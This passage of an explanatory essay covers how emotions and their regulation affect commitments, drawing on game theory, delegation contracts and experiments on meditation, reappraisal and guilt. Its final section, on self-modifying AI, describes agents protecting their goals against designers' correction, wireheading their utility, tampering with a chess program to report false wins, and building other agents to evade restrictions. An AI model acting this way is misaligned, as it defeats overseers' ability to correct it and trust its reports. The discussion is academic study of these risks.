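Against a reciprocal Ben, a selfish Ann gets 5 − 4p on average, because he sees through her with probability p, which leaves her with 1, and otherwise lets her take 5. She does better by being reciprocal when p is above about 0.69. The experiments on predicting cooperation found that people beat chance, which is 0.5, but with these payoffs they would have to be right more than about 69% of the time.

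At p = 0.8 there is an equilibrium in which each player is reciprocal with probability 25/49. Both players then cooperate 17 percent of the time and both defect 65 percent of the time. The authors' manuscript swaps these two figures. The players' choices are correlated, as they are on television. A player cooperates in about 65 percent of the cases where the other cooperates and in 12 percent of the cases where the other defects.

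This equilibrium is unstable. If the share of reciprocal players rises slightly above 25 in 49, they do better than selfish players, and if it falls slightly below, they do worse. Everyone being reciprocal is also an equilibrium, and so is everyone being selfish. When everyone is reciprocal, both players cooperate 64 percent of the time and earn 2.76 on average, which is well below 4 but much better than 1.

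Visibility also matters in economists' models of how preferences evolve. In these models, as in Frank's, material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, describe a result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) that if people are likely enough to observe each other's preferences, only outcomes that maximize the combined material payoff can be stable. For Ann and Ben, that outcome is mutual cooperation. If people meet at random and cannot observe preferences, the usual conclusion, according to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), is that evolution weakly favors those who pursue material payoff, meaning that they do at least as well as anyone else.

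The assumption that people meet at random is important. Heller and Mohlin note that unselfish preferences can survive even when others cannot observe them, if people with similar preferences tend to meet each other.

Their own model lets the ability to deceive evolve as well. People can become more sophisticated at a cost, and the extra sophistication gives them some chance of misleading a less sophisticated partner about what they will do. The effective cost of deception is the smallest possible ratio of the cost of extra sophistication to the chance that it works. Under fairly mild conditions, the best joint outcome is stable only if this effective cost exceeds what a player could gain by deviating from that outcome. Ann would gain 5 − 4 = 1 by cheating. If the extra sophistication costs 0.4 and works half the time, the effective cost is 0.8, so deception would undermine cooperation. If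 it costs 0.6 instead, the effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation could last.

### A second choice

In Winter and colleagues' model, players choose their emotions only once. The following example, which is not part of their model, lets one player choose again. Ann and Ben choose the reciprocal states described above, and each sees the other's state. Ben then cooperates in a way he can't take back, for example by shipping goods to Ann. Before Ann acts, she may choose her state again.

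If Ann keeps her reciprocal state, she cooperates and gets 4, but if she switches to caring only about material payoff, she defects and gets 5. If switching carries no penalty and she judges it by material payoff, she switches. Ben can work this out before he ships anything. He expects −4 if he cooperates and 1 if he doesn't, so he defects, and Ann defects in return. Each gets 1 instead of the 4 they would have got if Ann had been unable to switch.

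As in the promise game, stronger feelings would not sustain cooperation, but a higher edit cost would. If the cost is c, switching is worth 5 − c, so cooperation survives if c is above 1. The threshold is the same in Heller and Mohlin's model, because there too Ann gains 1 from exploiting Ben before costs are subtracted.

Suppose instead that Ben has not yet acted irrevocably, and that with probability q he notices the second edit in time to defect. Editing then gives Ann 5 − 4q − c on average, so she leaves her feelings alone when

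4q + c > 1.

Even if editing itself doesn't reduce Ann's payoff, Ben only has to catch slightly more than a quarter of edits. This is much easier than reading Ann correctly 69 percent of the time, mainly because Ben raises no false alarms in this example. In the television model, reciprocal players sometimes mistake each other for cheats and lose the benefits of cooperating. But Ben has to notice the edit before the goods have gone.

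If Ann judged the edit by her current values, she would refuse to switch, like the agent in the promise game that cared about its partner, because in her reciprocal state cheating Ben is worth −10 and cooperating is worth 4. In the original model, players choose a state by its material payoff and then act on the values of that state. They choose a state only once, so the model needs no rule for whether material payoff or the current state would govern a second choice.

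Winter and colleagues suggest that future work might let players change their mental states during a game, and could represent the persistence of emotions by making players keep a state for a fixed number of periods. They also remark that norms help people commit partly because people can't freely change their mental state from one game to the next.

### Secretly renegotiated contracts

Economists have studied something similar to the second choice. A player can hire a delegate instead of picking an emotion, and write a contract that gives the delegate a reason to be tough or generous. The contract serves the same purpose as the emotion, and renegotiating it is like editing the emotion again.

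*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) uses a small ultimatum game. Ann can propose 2 for herself and 1 for Ben, or 1 for herself and 2 for Ben. If Ben refuses, both get nothing. Playing for himself, Ben would accept either proposal, so Ann proposes the one that favors her. But Ben can hire a delegate whose pay depends on refusing an offer of 1 and accepting an offer of 2. If the contract is binding and Ann can see it, she offers Ben 2.

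If the contract is binding but hidden, Ann may make either offer, depending on what she expects the contract to say. This fits the earlier point that hidden pride can still support a threat. But if Ben and the delegate can renegotiate freely after Ann's offer, Ann will make the bad offer, whether or not she saw the original contract. She knows they will then rewrite the contract and accept, because refusing brings them nothing and accepting brings them 1 to share. Similarly, a proud person who could calm down at will after a low offer would receive low offers.

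But renegotiation can fail, and then the commitment may survive. Suppose Ben sees whether his delegate accepts but never sees Ann's offer. The contract requires the delegate to hand over 2 after accepting and 0.5 after refusing. If Ann makes the bad offer, the delegate would lose 1 by accepting and only 0.5 by refusing, so he would like a new contract. But Ben suspects that Ann made the good offer and that the delegate wants to keep more of it, so Ben rejects anything less than 2. Ann expects the delegate to refuse the bad offer, so she makes the good one. A self-editing agent might be protected in a similar way if the part that approves its edits could not check the facts that make an edit attractive.

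This protection does not hold in every game. Gerratana and Koçkesen give a second game in which the players want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome to coordinate on. In that game, the delegate can propose a new contract that leaves his employer better off whatever the other player did. The employer therefore accepts it without needing to know what the other player did, and the commitment fails.

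Other work also finds exceptions. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that hidden contracts cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of managing a delegate, and that employer and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. Otherwise, hidden contracts can sometimes commit the employer. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study cases where delegates have private information and the parties announce contracts publicly but can renegotiate them in secret. Whether the announcement has any effect depends on how each side's best action varies with the other's, and on whether the other side's actions help or harm the employer.

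There is some experimental evidence that locking in a choice helps. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), delegating to an autonomous agent seems to work as a commitment in behavioral experiments, because participants cannot change course during the game. Delegating also reduces the effect of their emotional reactions to what others do.

An agent can therefore choose its emotions and still make commitments, if others know what it has chosen and the choice lasts until it acts. But if it can secretly choose again without penalty, and judges the new choice by material payoff, its first choice gives others no reason to rely on it.

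## People who regulate anger, guilt and compassion

People can also change a feeling after others have started to rely on it, though usually only in part. If the argument so far is right, people who are good at calming themselves should make weaker threats, and people who are good at talking themselves out of guilt should break more promises. Psychologists have come close to testing the first prediction many times, mostly with the ultimatum game, but their evidence on the second is less direct.

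A responder who refuses an offer in this game leaves both players with nothing. Still, according to *Does interoceptive awareness affect the ability to regulate unfair treatment by others?*, people typically refuse about half of all offers of a fifth of the sum or less. The risk of refusal works as a threat even if nobody states it.

### Meditators and unfair offers

Mindfulness meditation trains people to observe their thoughts and feelings without judging them. *Mindfulness training increases cooperative decision making in economic exchanges* (Kirk, Gu and colleagues, 2016) builds on an earlier comparison of 26 experienced Buddhist meditators with 40 people who did not meditate. The meditators had practiced for an average of 9.5 years, according to the review *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*. In a brain scanner, participants responded to offers to divide $20, each supposedly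 from a different person. Meditators accepted offers of $1 54 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others.

We can estimate what this does to the implicit threat by working out what a proposer would earn on average from each offer.

| Offer to the responder | Meditators accept | Proposer's average | Non-meditators accept | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 54% | $10.26 | 28% | $5.32 |
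| $2 | 61% | $10.98 | 42% | $7.56 |
| $6 | 88% | $12.32 | 95% | $13.30 |

Of these three offers, $6 would earn a proposer the most from either group. A proposer who offered $2 instead would earn $5.74 less on average against non-meditators, but only $1.34 less against meditators. So the prospect of a refusal still protects the meditators, but by a much smaller margin. We can't tell from this experiment whether real proposers would exploit this, because the experimenters fixed all the offers beforehand. A proposer would also have to know, or guess, that the responder was unusually calm.

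People who take up meditation may have been more accepting to begin with, so Kirk and colleagues recruited people at a university who wanted to cope better with everyday stress and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of mindfulness or relaxation classes. Both courses involved a long weekly session and about 15 minutes of daily practice. Before the classes, each group accepted an offer of $1 out of $20 on 24 percent of trials. Afterwards, the 26 people in the mindfulness group accepted it on 44 percent of trials and the 24 in the relaxation group on 19 percent. Mindfulness training reliably raised acceptance of offers between $1 and $3 but made no clear difference to more generous ones.

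The training affected people differently. Seventeen people in the mindfulness group accepted more offers than before, but so did ten in the relaxation group. Those who practiced more at home did not reliably change more.

It is also unclear whether the training reduced anger. A mood questionnaire showed no change. Kirk and colleagues think that mindfulness leaves the negative feeling in place but makes people better at not acting on it. They base this partly on activity in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in awareness of emotion. In both groups, the people who had become less willing to accept unfair offers showed more activity there when they received one.

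If this is right, mindfulness changes how a feeling affects action, which is just as bad for credibility as changing the feeling itself. A proposer might correctly see that the responder is angry and still be wrong to expect a refusal.

In the earlier comparison, 9 of the 40 non-meditators and 14 of the 26 meditators accepted more than 85 percent of the two lowest offers. The non-meditators who did this showed more activity in a frontal region that researchers associate with self-control. The meditators did not, so perhaps long practice had made it easier for them to set their anger aside. The groups were small, though, and brain activity is a loose measure of effort. In the randomized experiment, the same difference appeared only when the researchers considerably relaxed their statistical threshold.

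Kirk and colleagues describe accepting an unfair offer as cooperative, because both players end up with more money. That is true of any single offer, but if proposers learned that low offers usually succeed, they would have less reason to make fair ones, and the calm responders might end up worse off.

### Reinterpreting the offer

Reappraisal can also make people less likely to refuse. *Emotion Regulation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how a player might respond to a betrayal by thinking "it's just a game" or supposing that the other player made a mistake. The paper also mentions an ultimatum game experiment in which participants learned to see the proposer's intentions as either less negative or more negative. They refused fewer unfair offers when they took the milder view, and more offers than usual when they took the harsher one. People can therefore use reappraisal to strengthen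 a threat to refuse as well as to weaken it.

Some people reappraise without being told to. *The Influence of Emotion on Fairness-Related Decision Making*, a review, describes studies in which responders wrote down their first thoughts and what they considered next. Some stayed angry and refused the offer, while others talked themselves into a calmer view and accepted it. This evidence is correlational, so people who were going to take the money anyway may have just described their choice in calmer terms.

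Reappraisal usually changes a belief as well as a feeling. Someone who decides that the proposer probably needed the money may accept the offer because it no longer seems unfair. Reappraisal is limited because people have to find the new interpretation at least somewhat believable. A deliberate insult should therefore be harder to reappraise than an ambiguous one, so threats to punish clear wrongs may be more reliable.

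The other side can also supply the new interpretation, as when a proposer tries to regulate the responder's anger by saying that he has rent to pay. *Differences in other-directed emotion regulation tracks connectivity between amygdala and prefrontal regions* notes that most research on emotion regulation and decisions has studied people regulating only their own feelings. Such research leaves out Schelling's case, in which the target of a failed threat helps the threatener calm down.

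The experiment on chosen anger mentioned in the last section tested whether people can produce anger when it pays. It used a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the recipient has no say. The experimenters gave some recipients a financial incentive to be angry at low offers. Those recipients reported more anger than other participants, and their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with arousal, were higher for low offers than for high ones.

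People can apparently work themselves into a state with the bodily signs of anger because they have a reason to. But the effort to feel an emotion might itself cause physical arousal. Since recipients couldn't refuse, we also don't know whether their anger would have led them to give up money, or how long it would have lasted once they had nothing to gain from it.

### Do people refuse because they are angry?

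All this matters less if refusals don't depend on anger. Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2010), in *Are irrational reactions to unfairness truly emotionally-driven?*, had 34 people respond to offers of €1 to €5 out of €10. Sometimes they decided for themselves and sometimes for the next participant, who would get the money. They believed the proposer would learn of their answers only at the end, so they could not hope to teach him to be fairer.

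In a study by Civai and colleagues, participants refused 36 percent of the offers when playing for themselves and 38 percent when playing for someone else. But when they refused an offer of €1, their skin conductance was higher only if they were refusing for themselves. They rarely turned down money that a computer simply gave away, so they were objecting to unfair division. The researchers concluded that negative emotion cannot fully explain refusals. If people refuse on principle, calming them down might not change what they do.

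This conclusion is uncertain because participants may have felt a mild indignation that skin conductance did not pick up. After the game, they rated a €1 offer to the other person as unpleasant, though less so than a €1 offer to themselves.

More importantly, people who refused on someone else's behalf gave up none of their own money, so they had no temptation to overcome. People may need quite a lot of anger to uphold a principle when it requires a sacrifice, even if they need none otherwise. Since commitments are a problem only when keeping them requires a sacrifice, the relevant case is the one where people refused for themselves, and the arousal was present in that case.

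*An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* notes that people refuse far fewer unfair offers if they think a computer made them. Anger or principle could explain this, because we don't usually get angry with a computer for being greedy or hold it to standards of fairness. Probably both contribute. The experiments with meditation and reappraisal show that people can partly regulate their willingness to refuse, but the trained group in Kirk and colleagues' experiment still refused more than half of the $1 offers.

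### Reappraising guilt

Promises depend on other feelings, including guilt. In *Rethinking reappraisal*, Feinberg, Ford and Flynn (2020) tested whether people who reappraise their guilt behave worse. In a laboratory experiment, they gave 245 people $15 each to divide with strangers and asked half of them to reduce their guilt by rethinking the task. They advised the others to read the instructions carefully. On average, the reappraisers kept $10.01 and the others kept $8.81.

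Guilt rose during the task in the comparison group, from 2.07 to 2.60 on a seven-point scale, but hardly changed among the reappraisers. People who felt less guilty also kept more. However, they rated their guilt after deciding how much to keep, so some may have been greedy first and reappraised afterwards. Feinberg and colleagues think this is unlikely because it would not explain the extra greed. Another possible explanation is that people took the instruction to feel less guilty as permission to keep more.

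The researchers knew about that problem and ran an online experiment with a less obvious connection. They asked people to write about something that had made them feel very guilty. Half then reappraised the event, while the other half practiced accepting their emotions without trying to change them. In what looked like a separate task, everyone unscrambled seven words and reported how long it took, and the five fastest would get $10. The web page secretly timed them. Among the 290 people in the analysis, more of the reappraisers than the others reported a time at least five seconds faster than their real one, though the difference was fairly small.

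This experiment gives a rough idea of how much guilt people can remove. The reappraisers' guilt fell from 4.64 to 3.35, while acceptance made almost no difference. If the scale started at 1, as it did in the laboratory experiment, the reappraisers removed about 35 percent of their guilt.

We can put that figure into the promise game. If editing lowers an agent's payoff by 1, an agent that can remove 35 percent of its guilt keeps the promise when G is above about 7.7, compared with 6 if it can't edit. So being able to reappraise changes the behavior only of agents whose guilt falls between those two numbers. We shouldn't take the numbers too seriously, because ratings of guilt are not payoffs and this was guilt about a past event. But they illustrate how reappraisal could make some people cheat while leaving most people's behavior unchanged.

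Feinberg and colleagues also found the pattern outside these experiments. Employees who more often reappraised guilt and shame were more satisfied and less burnt out, but they also admitted to more counterproductive behavior at work, which includes cheating on expenses and lying about absences. In a heated practice negotiation among business students, those who reappraised more behaved less ethically, with a correlation of 0.28. Here, bad behavior could instead lead to more reappraisal, since people who behave badly have more guilt to reappraise.

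### Losing guilt by accident

People can also reduce their guilt without meaning to. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2022) describes eight experiments with more than 1,400 people. The University of Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022) gives details of several. In the first, participants wrote about either something they felt guilty about or the previous day. They then listened to eight minutes of recorded instructions to either focus on their breathing or let their minds wander. Those who focused on their breathing felt less guilty, whichever topic they had written about.

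In two of the other experiments, people wrote about someone they had wronged and then divided an imaginary $100 between a birthday present for that person, a charity for flood victims and themselves. Those who had meditated gave the wronged person about 17 percent less. The difference in guilt statistically accounted for the difference in giving.

Eight minutes is very little time to spend changing a motivation. These participants were not trying to escape their guilt, so this was not self-editing in the strict sense. Someone who meditates to sleep better might become slower to apologize without ever deciding to. Andrew Hafenbrack, who led the research, compares a short meditation to an aspirin for a headache and warns that it may sometimes relax a person's morals.

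These findings concern the guilt people feel after they have wronged someone, which moves them to make amends. In the promise game, foreseen guilt kept the agent honest. An agent that lost only the guilt felt afterwards might still keep its promises but would be less likely to make amends when it broke one.

The prospect of guilt seems to influence people over longer periods. Feinberg and colleagues cite a study in which business students who expected to feel guiltier about imagined misdeeds behaved more ethically over the following weeks. This is some evidence that ordinary consciences are stable, but the study was correlational and its participants weren't trying to get rid of their guilt.

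The link between meditation and generosity probably depends on guilt. *When it really counts* found that people's general mindfulness did not predict whether they gave to charity. Most charitable giving is not an attempt to make up for a wrong, so there may have been little guilt for mindfulness to reduce. The study of birthday presents used hypothetical amounts, and people may be more careful about a real debt to a friend.

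Which unpleasant feeling a person removes may also matter. In *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, people who rated their guilt higher gave more compensation, and guilt had about twice the effect of shame. Feinberg and colleagues observe that shame can make people hide instead of behaving better. If so, someone who got rid of shame but kept guilt might lose little reliability.

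Guilt has other effects that can look like conscience. In the first experiment of *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty*, people made to feel guilty preferred a safe option, which was also the only one that allowed them to make amends. They may have wanted to repair the harm, or guilt may have made them cautious.

### What makes people keep a promise

None of these experiments asked people to regulate their guilt about a promise. Research also hasn't established how far guilt motivates people to keep promises. One theory is that people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone who expects them to. Another is that they have absorbed a rule that they should keep their word, and follow it whatever the other person expects.

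Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another's Feeling?*, tested these two theories against each other with a trust game, in which one player must decide whether to rely on another. Players who could make a promise, even one that nobody would enforce, cooperated more. The pattern fitted the rule-based theory rather than the theory based on guilt about disappointed expectations.

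Participants in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* gave similar explanations. They mentioned the duty to honor an agreement, and one wrote that nothing had bound them to pay "except my own moral values". But people don't always explain their own behavior accurately. The researchers say they can't rule out guilt about letting the other person down as a motive, and they point to recent work in which both duty and guilt play a part.

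If people keep promises because of a rule, they might keep them even after removing their guilt towards the other person, much as someone might refuse an unfair offer on principle. But breaking a rule can feel bad even if nobody is disappointed, and a person could reappraise that feeling by deciding that the promise was trivial or that circumstances had changed. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests which feeling an experimenter should try to regulate, but it doesn't show that people keep promises without any feeling.

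A direct test would be fairly easy to run using the design of *Promises on the go*. In that field experiment, researchers outside a university cafeteria offered students either €1 with no conditions, or €4 if they promised to leave €2 in a sealed envelope at the exit. Nobody could link an envelope to a student, so students had no reputational reason to leave the money. Even those who intended to keep everything had a reason to promise. A comparison group could take €4 without promising and return any amount or nothing.

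An experimenter could take the students who had made a promise and ask half of them to reappraise their guilt on the way to the exit. If that half paid back less often than the other, and reappraisal made less difference among students who had promised nothing, that would be good evidence that regulating guilt weakens promises in particular. The experiment would closely reproduce the promise game, because the students could edit their guilt after somebody had trusted them. We currently have evidence that reappraisal makes people somewhat greedier and more willing to cheat, but we have to infer that it would also make them less likely to keep their word.

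### Compassion as a substitute for guilt

In the last of the eight meditation experiments, participants wrote about someone they had wronged, then either concentrated on their breathing or practiced loving-kindness meditation, which involves picturing other people and wishing them well. The loving-kindness group expressed stronger intentions to contact the person they had hurt, apologize and make up. They were more focused on others and reported more feelings of love, which accounted for the difference.

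This resembles the agent in the promise game that cared about its partner and so did not need guilt. Matthew LaPalme, one of the researchers, suggests that loving-kindness meditation might relieve stress without making people less willing to repair harm. He may be right, but the experiment compared it only with breathing meditation, which reduces repair. Loving-kindness meditation may have made people more willing than usual to make amends, or it may have reduced their willingness less than breathing meditation did. The experiment also measured intentions, which are easier to express than to carry out.

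Kirk and colleagues cite reports that compassion meditation makes people more willing to help others and less willing to pay to punish them. Someone who cultivated compassion might therefore make more reliable promises but weaker threats. In Winter and colleagues' model, such kindness can encourage others to cheat.

People can also reduce their compassion or avoid feeling it. Someone who has promised to help a sick relative might visit less often because the visits are distressing. In Gross's model, this would be situation selection. It is among the easiest ways to edit a motive because the person never has to struggle with the feeling. Others may find it hard to tell whether the person is avoiding the visits or is just busy.

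### When regulation helps

Regulating emotions can support commitments as well as threaten them, because people often break commitments over feelings they failed to control. Two business partners may fall out over a misunderstanding, and each may be angry enough to retaliate even if it harms them too. If one assumes that the other made a mistake, they can accept an apology and continue working together. *Emotion Regulation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggests that people who reduce their anger in this way may be more willing to let a partner repair broken trust.

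Anger can also affect how people treat those who haven't wronged them. In *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, proposers in the ultimatum game offered an average of $2.85 to their counterpart from an earlier speech task and $4.06 to someone else. Those who reappraised offered more overall than those who distracted themselves ($3.90 against $3.41), but reappraisal did not reliably narrow the gap between offers to the two counterparts. Because the comparison was with distraction, we can't tell whether reappraisal raised offers or distraction lowered them.

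Reappraisal made responders less likely to enforce fairness, but it may have made proposers more likely to offer it. If everyone in a group became calmer at the same time, their weaker threats might therefore harm them less than they would harm a single calm person among greedy people.

Cravings are a simpler case, because a craving almost always works against the commitment. Someone who has resolved to stop taking drugs would be more reliable if they could switch the craving off. *Calm and smart?*, a review of meditation and decision making, includes a trial with people who abused several drugs. Eighteen took a seven-week mindfulness course and 16 received the standard community treatment. The mindfulness group improved on a gambling task in which players have to resist large immediate wins to do better overall. This is weak evidence about keeping a resolution, because the trial was very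 small and the task is very different from staying off drugs. The review also covers a study of 309 people in which those who were more mindful had less severe gambling problems, but that finding is correlational.

Fear can make people either more or less likely to keep a commitment. It may stop a witness from giving the evidence she promised, in which case calming herself would help her keep her word. But Feinberg and colleagues point out that fear also makes people careful, so an employee who has promised to follow safety procedures might be less reliable without it. They also cite evidence that sadness can make people persevere longer with a task. To predict the effect of editing a feeling, we have to know what the person committed to do and whether the feeling makes them more or less likely to do it when they are tempted not to. Knowing whether the feeling is pleasant isn't enough.

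Even guilt may need some regulation. The employees who reappraised their guilt and shame behaved worse in some respects, but they were also less burnt out, and people who burn out often can't keep long commitments. A doctor who never forgave herself for a mistake might leave the profession and let down her future patients. Ford and Troy (2019) argue that people who try reappraisal often fail to change their emotions as they wish, and that succeeding isn't always useful. Such failures can help people keep commitments, because someone who can't fully reappraise their guilt still feels some of it when tempted.

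People use the same skills to regulate feelings that support their commitments and feelings that pull them away from those commitments. Ideally they would regulate only the second kind, but they often have to decide which kind a feeling is at the moment of temptation. Someone who wants to break a promise can easily come to see guilt as an unhealthy emotion they would be better off without.

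## Artificial agents that can rewrite their own goals

People who decide that their guilt is unhealthy usually think about how they would feel without it. An artificial agent that could rewrite its own goals might instead consider what it would do after the change, and whether it currently wants that done. An agent that considers this has a strong reason to keep its goals, so commitments that rest on those goals could be stable even if editing them took no effort.

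### Why an agent would protect its goals

In the best-known argument for this, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will try to protect their utility functions from modification. An agent chooses the actions it expects to serve its goals. Rewriting those goals is an action with unusually large effects, because it changes everything the agent does later. The agent would then pursue its new goals at the expense of its present ones. Since it judges the change by its present goals, it chooses not to make it.

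In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an arsonist who persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The edited agent would work against its old goal, not just neglect it.

He allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards it for having a stored utility function of zero. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save memory, if it expects never to need that part. Or it might change its goals because others will then treat it differently. For instance, it might add a desire for retribution to deter attackers. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests that it might become an agent that always honors contracts.

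Apart from these cases, the argument depends on the agent judging the edit by its current values and correctly predicting what the edit will do. An agent may fail to do either.

### Three ways to value a future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses, without restriction, the utility function it will have at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each later step by a further factor of γ, which is below 1, so its total discounted utility can be at most 1/(1 − γ).

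They define three agents, which differ in how they value a possible future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its own behavior as if the edit would not change it.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but recognizes that its edited self will act on the edited goals.

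Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug lets it type a command in place of a move, and the command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Suppose each agent has ten games left, and ignore discounting. It will win eight if it tries to win, but only one if it doesn't care. These numbers are invented. The agents value their options as follows.

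| Agent | Keep the goal of winning | Switch to the easier goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent switches to the new goal because that goal will be fully satisfied whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing such a goal is the best possible policy for a hedonistic agent. After switching, the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being shut down. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers give an agent this kind of incentive when they build it to maximize its reward at every moment, as in reinforcement learning.

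Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the switch. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to keep playing well afterwards, so it might switch by accident and then lose nine games out of ten.

A hedonistic agent that can rewrite its goals can't be relied on to keep any promise, however much it cares about promises now, because it could replace that concern with a goal that anything would satisfy. People reason in a similar way when they reappraise their guilt to feel fine about what they did.

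### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. Let π<sub>1</sub> be its original policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π<sub>t</sub> be the policy it has at step t after any edits. Let Q<sub>1</sub>(h, a) be the value, by the original utility function, that the agent expects from taking action a after history h. Then, for every history that the agent actually reaches,

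Q<sub>1</sub>(h, π<sub>t</sub>(h)) = Q<sub>1</sub>(h, π<sub>1</sub>(h)).

No matter how often the agent has edited itself, its actions serve its original goals as well as they would have without the edits.

The proof starts with an agent considering a successor that would act worse, by the original goals, after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so choosing this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. An agent that always takes the best option won't choose it. The successor it does choose is therefore just as good at the original task, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice.

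The agent may still make harmless edits, such as speeding up its code. Its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-editing to its goals, which is useful because a penalty that spared beneficial edits would be hard to write. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one best policy avoids self-editing. Everitt and colleagues show the more reassuring result that every best policy avoids harmful self-editing.

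The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to start out as a perfect optimizer that values the future realistically, and it has to know how each edit would change its behavior. Neither its utility nor what it observes may depend directly on which edits it has made. This last condition excludes a partner who sees the agent's motives and responds to them, as Ann and Ben do when they choose their emotions. The theorem can therefore show that a commitment would be stable, but not that anyone would have reason to believe in it.

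Stable goals also have disadvantages. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goals, it will resist their attempts to correct them. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually, it may edit itself to stop learning and keep the goals it has so far. The theorem doesn't rule out other forms of cheating. The chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins.

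This stability could be dangerous for threats. Schelling noted that both sides would gain by undoing a threat that has failed. But an agent that values retaliation for its own sake would refuse a proposal to calm down, because it would judge the proposal by that value.

### Guilt as a cost and guilt as a value

Whether a realistic agent would protect its guilt depends on the role that guilt plays in its utility function.

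In the earlier promise game, the agent gets 10 by keeping its promise and 16 by breaking it. Suppose the edit lowers its payoff by 1. One agent counts feeling guilty as a loss of 10. Another counts breaking a promise as a loss of 10, whether or not it feels guilty. Both would keep the promise without an edit, but the difference in their values matters when they consider editing.

| | Keep the promise | Edit, then break the promise |
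|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes the feeling | 10 | 16 − 1 = 15 |
| Agent that dislikes breaking promises | 10 | 16 − 1 − 10 = 5 |

Both agents judge the edit by their current values and predict its results correctly. The agent that dislikes guilt removes the feeling, because it wants a future without guilt. The other agent could remove its concern for promises just as easily, but it doesn't, because it now values keeping its word more than the result of the edit. Strengthening a merely unpleasant feeling therefore gives an agent more reason to remove it, whereas strengthening a value the agent uses to judge the edit makes the edit less attractive.

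The theorem doesn't cover the agent that dislikes the feeling, because that agent's utility depends on whether it has made the edit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper about goals that accept correction, gives a definition that separates the two cases. Suppose we judge futures by the agent's present goal, and cap the value of any future in which that goal has changed at the value of the same future with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal gave the agent an incentive to tamper with itself. If we treat the capacity for guilt as part of the goal, a cap of 10 would remove the first agent's reason to edit, since it had expected 15. The cap would make no difference to the agent that expected 5.

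Omohundro asks whether designers could stop a system from improving itself by making it feel nauseous, a feeling close to guilt, at the thought of changing its code. He thinks the system would treat the nausea as another problem to solve. It might build another agent to do the forbidden computing, or add a layer of software that it could change without touching its own code. Similarly, an agent with a painful conscience could hire someone without one to cheat for it.

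Whether an agent would accept such an arrangement also depends on exactly what it values. An agent that only wants not to break promises itself might accept, while one that cares what happens to its partner would not. Human guilt usually mixes the unpleasant feeling with concern for the other person, so people are probably somewhere between the two agents in the table.

### Small errors that grow

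No real agent optimizes perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to the theorem when an agent makes small mistakes. It keeps Everitt and colleagues' model but replaces the perfect agent with one whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected discounted utility.

Such an agent can accept an edit that does great damage later, because discounting makes the damage look small now. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ at step 1. If the agent tolerates a loss of ε at step 1, it may therefore tolerate a later loss of up to ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>. The total can't exceed the most the agent could have got, so the bound on the expected loss at step t is

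min(ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent could get at most 10, and its initial error is 1 percent of that maximum. The bound then grows as follows.

| Step | Largest expected loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 and later | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. In their construction, one action yields 1 at every step and the other yields nothing. The agent passes control to a new policy at each step, and with these numbers the first 44 policies choose the action that yields 1 and all later ones choose the other. Measured from step 1, the total loss is only 0.097, which is within the permitted error. From step 45 on, the agent loses everything it could still have gained. An agent that couldn't edit itself, and whose errors stayed within 0.1 in every situation,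 would never lose this much.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in the model. Suppose an agent optimizes perfectly, but its utility function differs from the correct one by up to 0.01 at each step. It can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, and that limit is the same at step 1 and step 1,000. If instead its beliefs about what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65, which also doesn't grow over time. Such an agent keeps choosing what is best according to its slightly wrong utility function or beliefs, so it never accepts an edit that would make it worse by that standard. The same holds for an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

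Setting ε to zero recovers Everitt and colleagues' theorem, with the small correction that the equality holds with probability one, not in every conceivable case.

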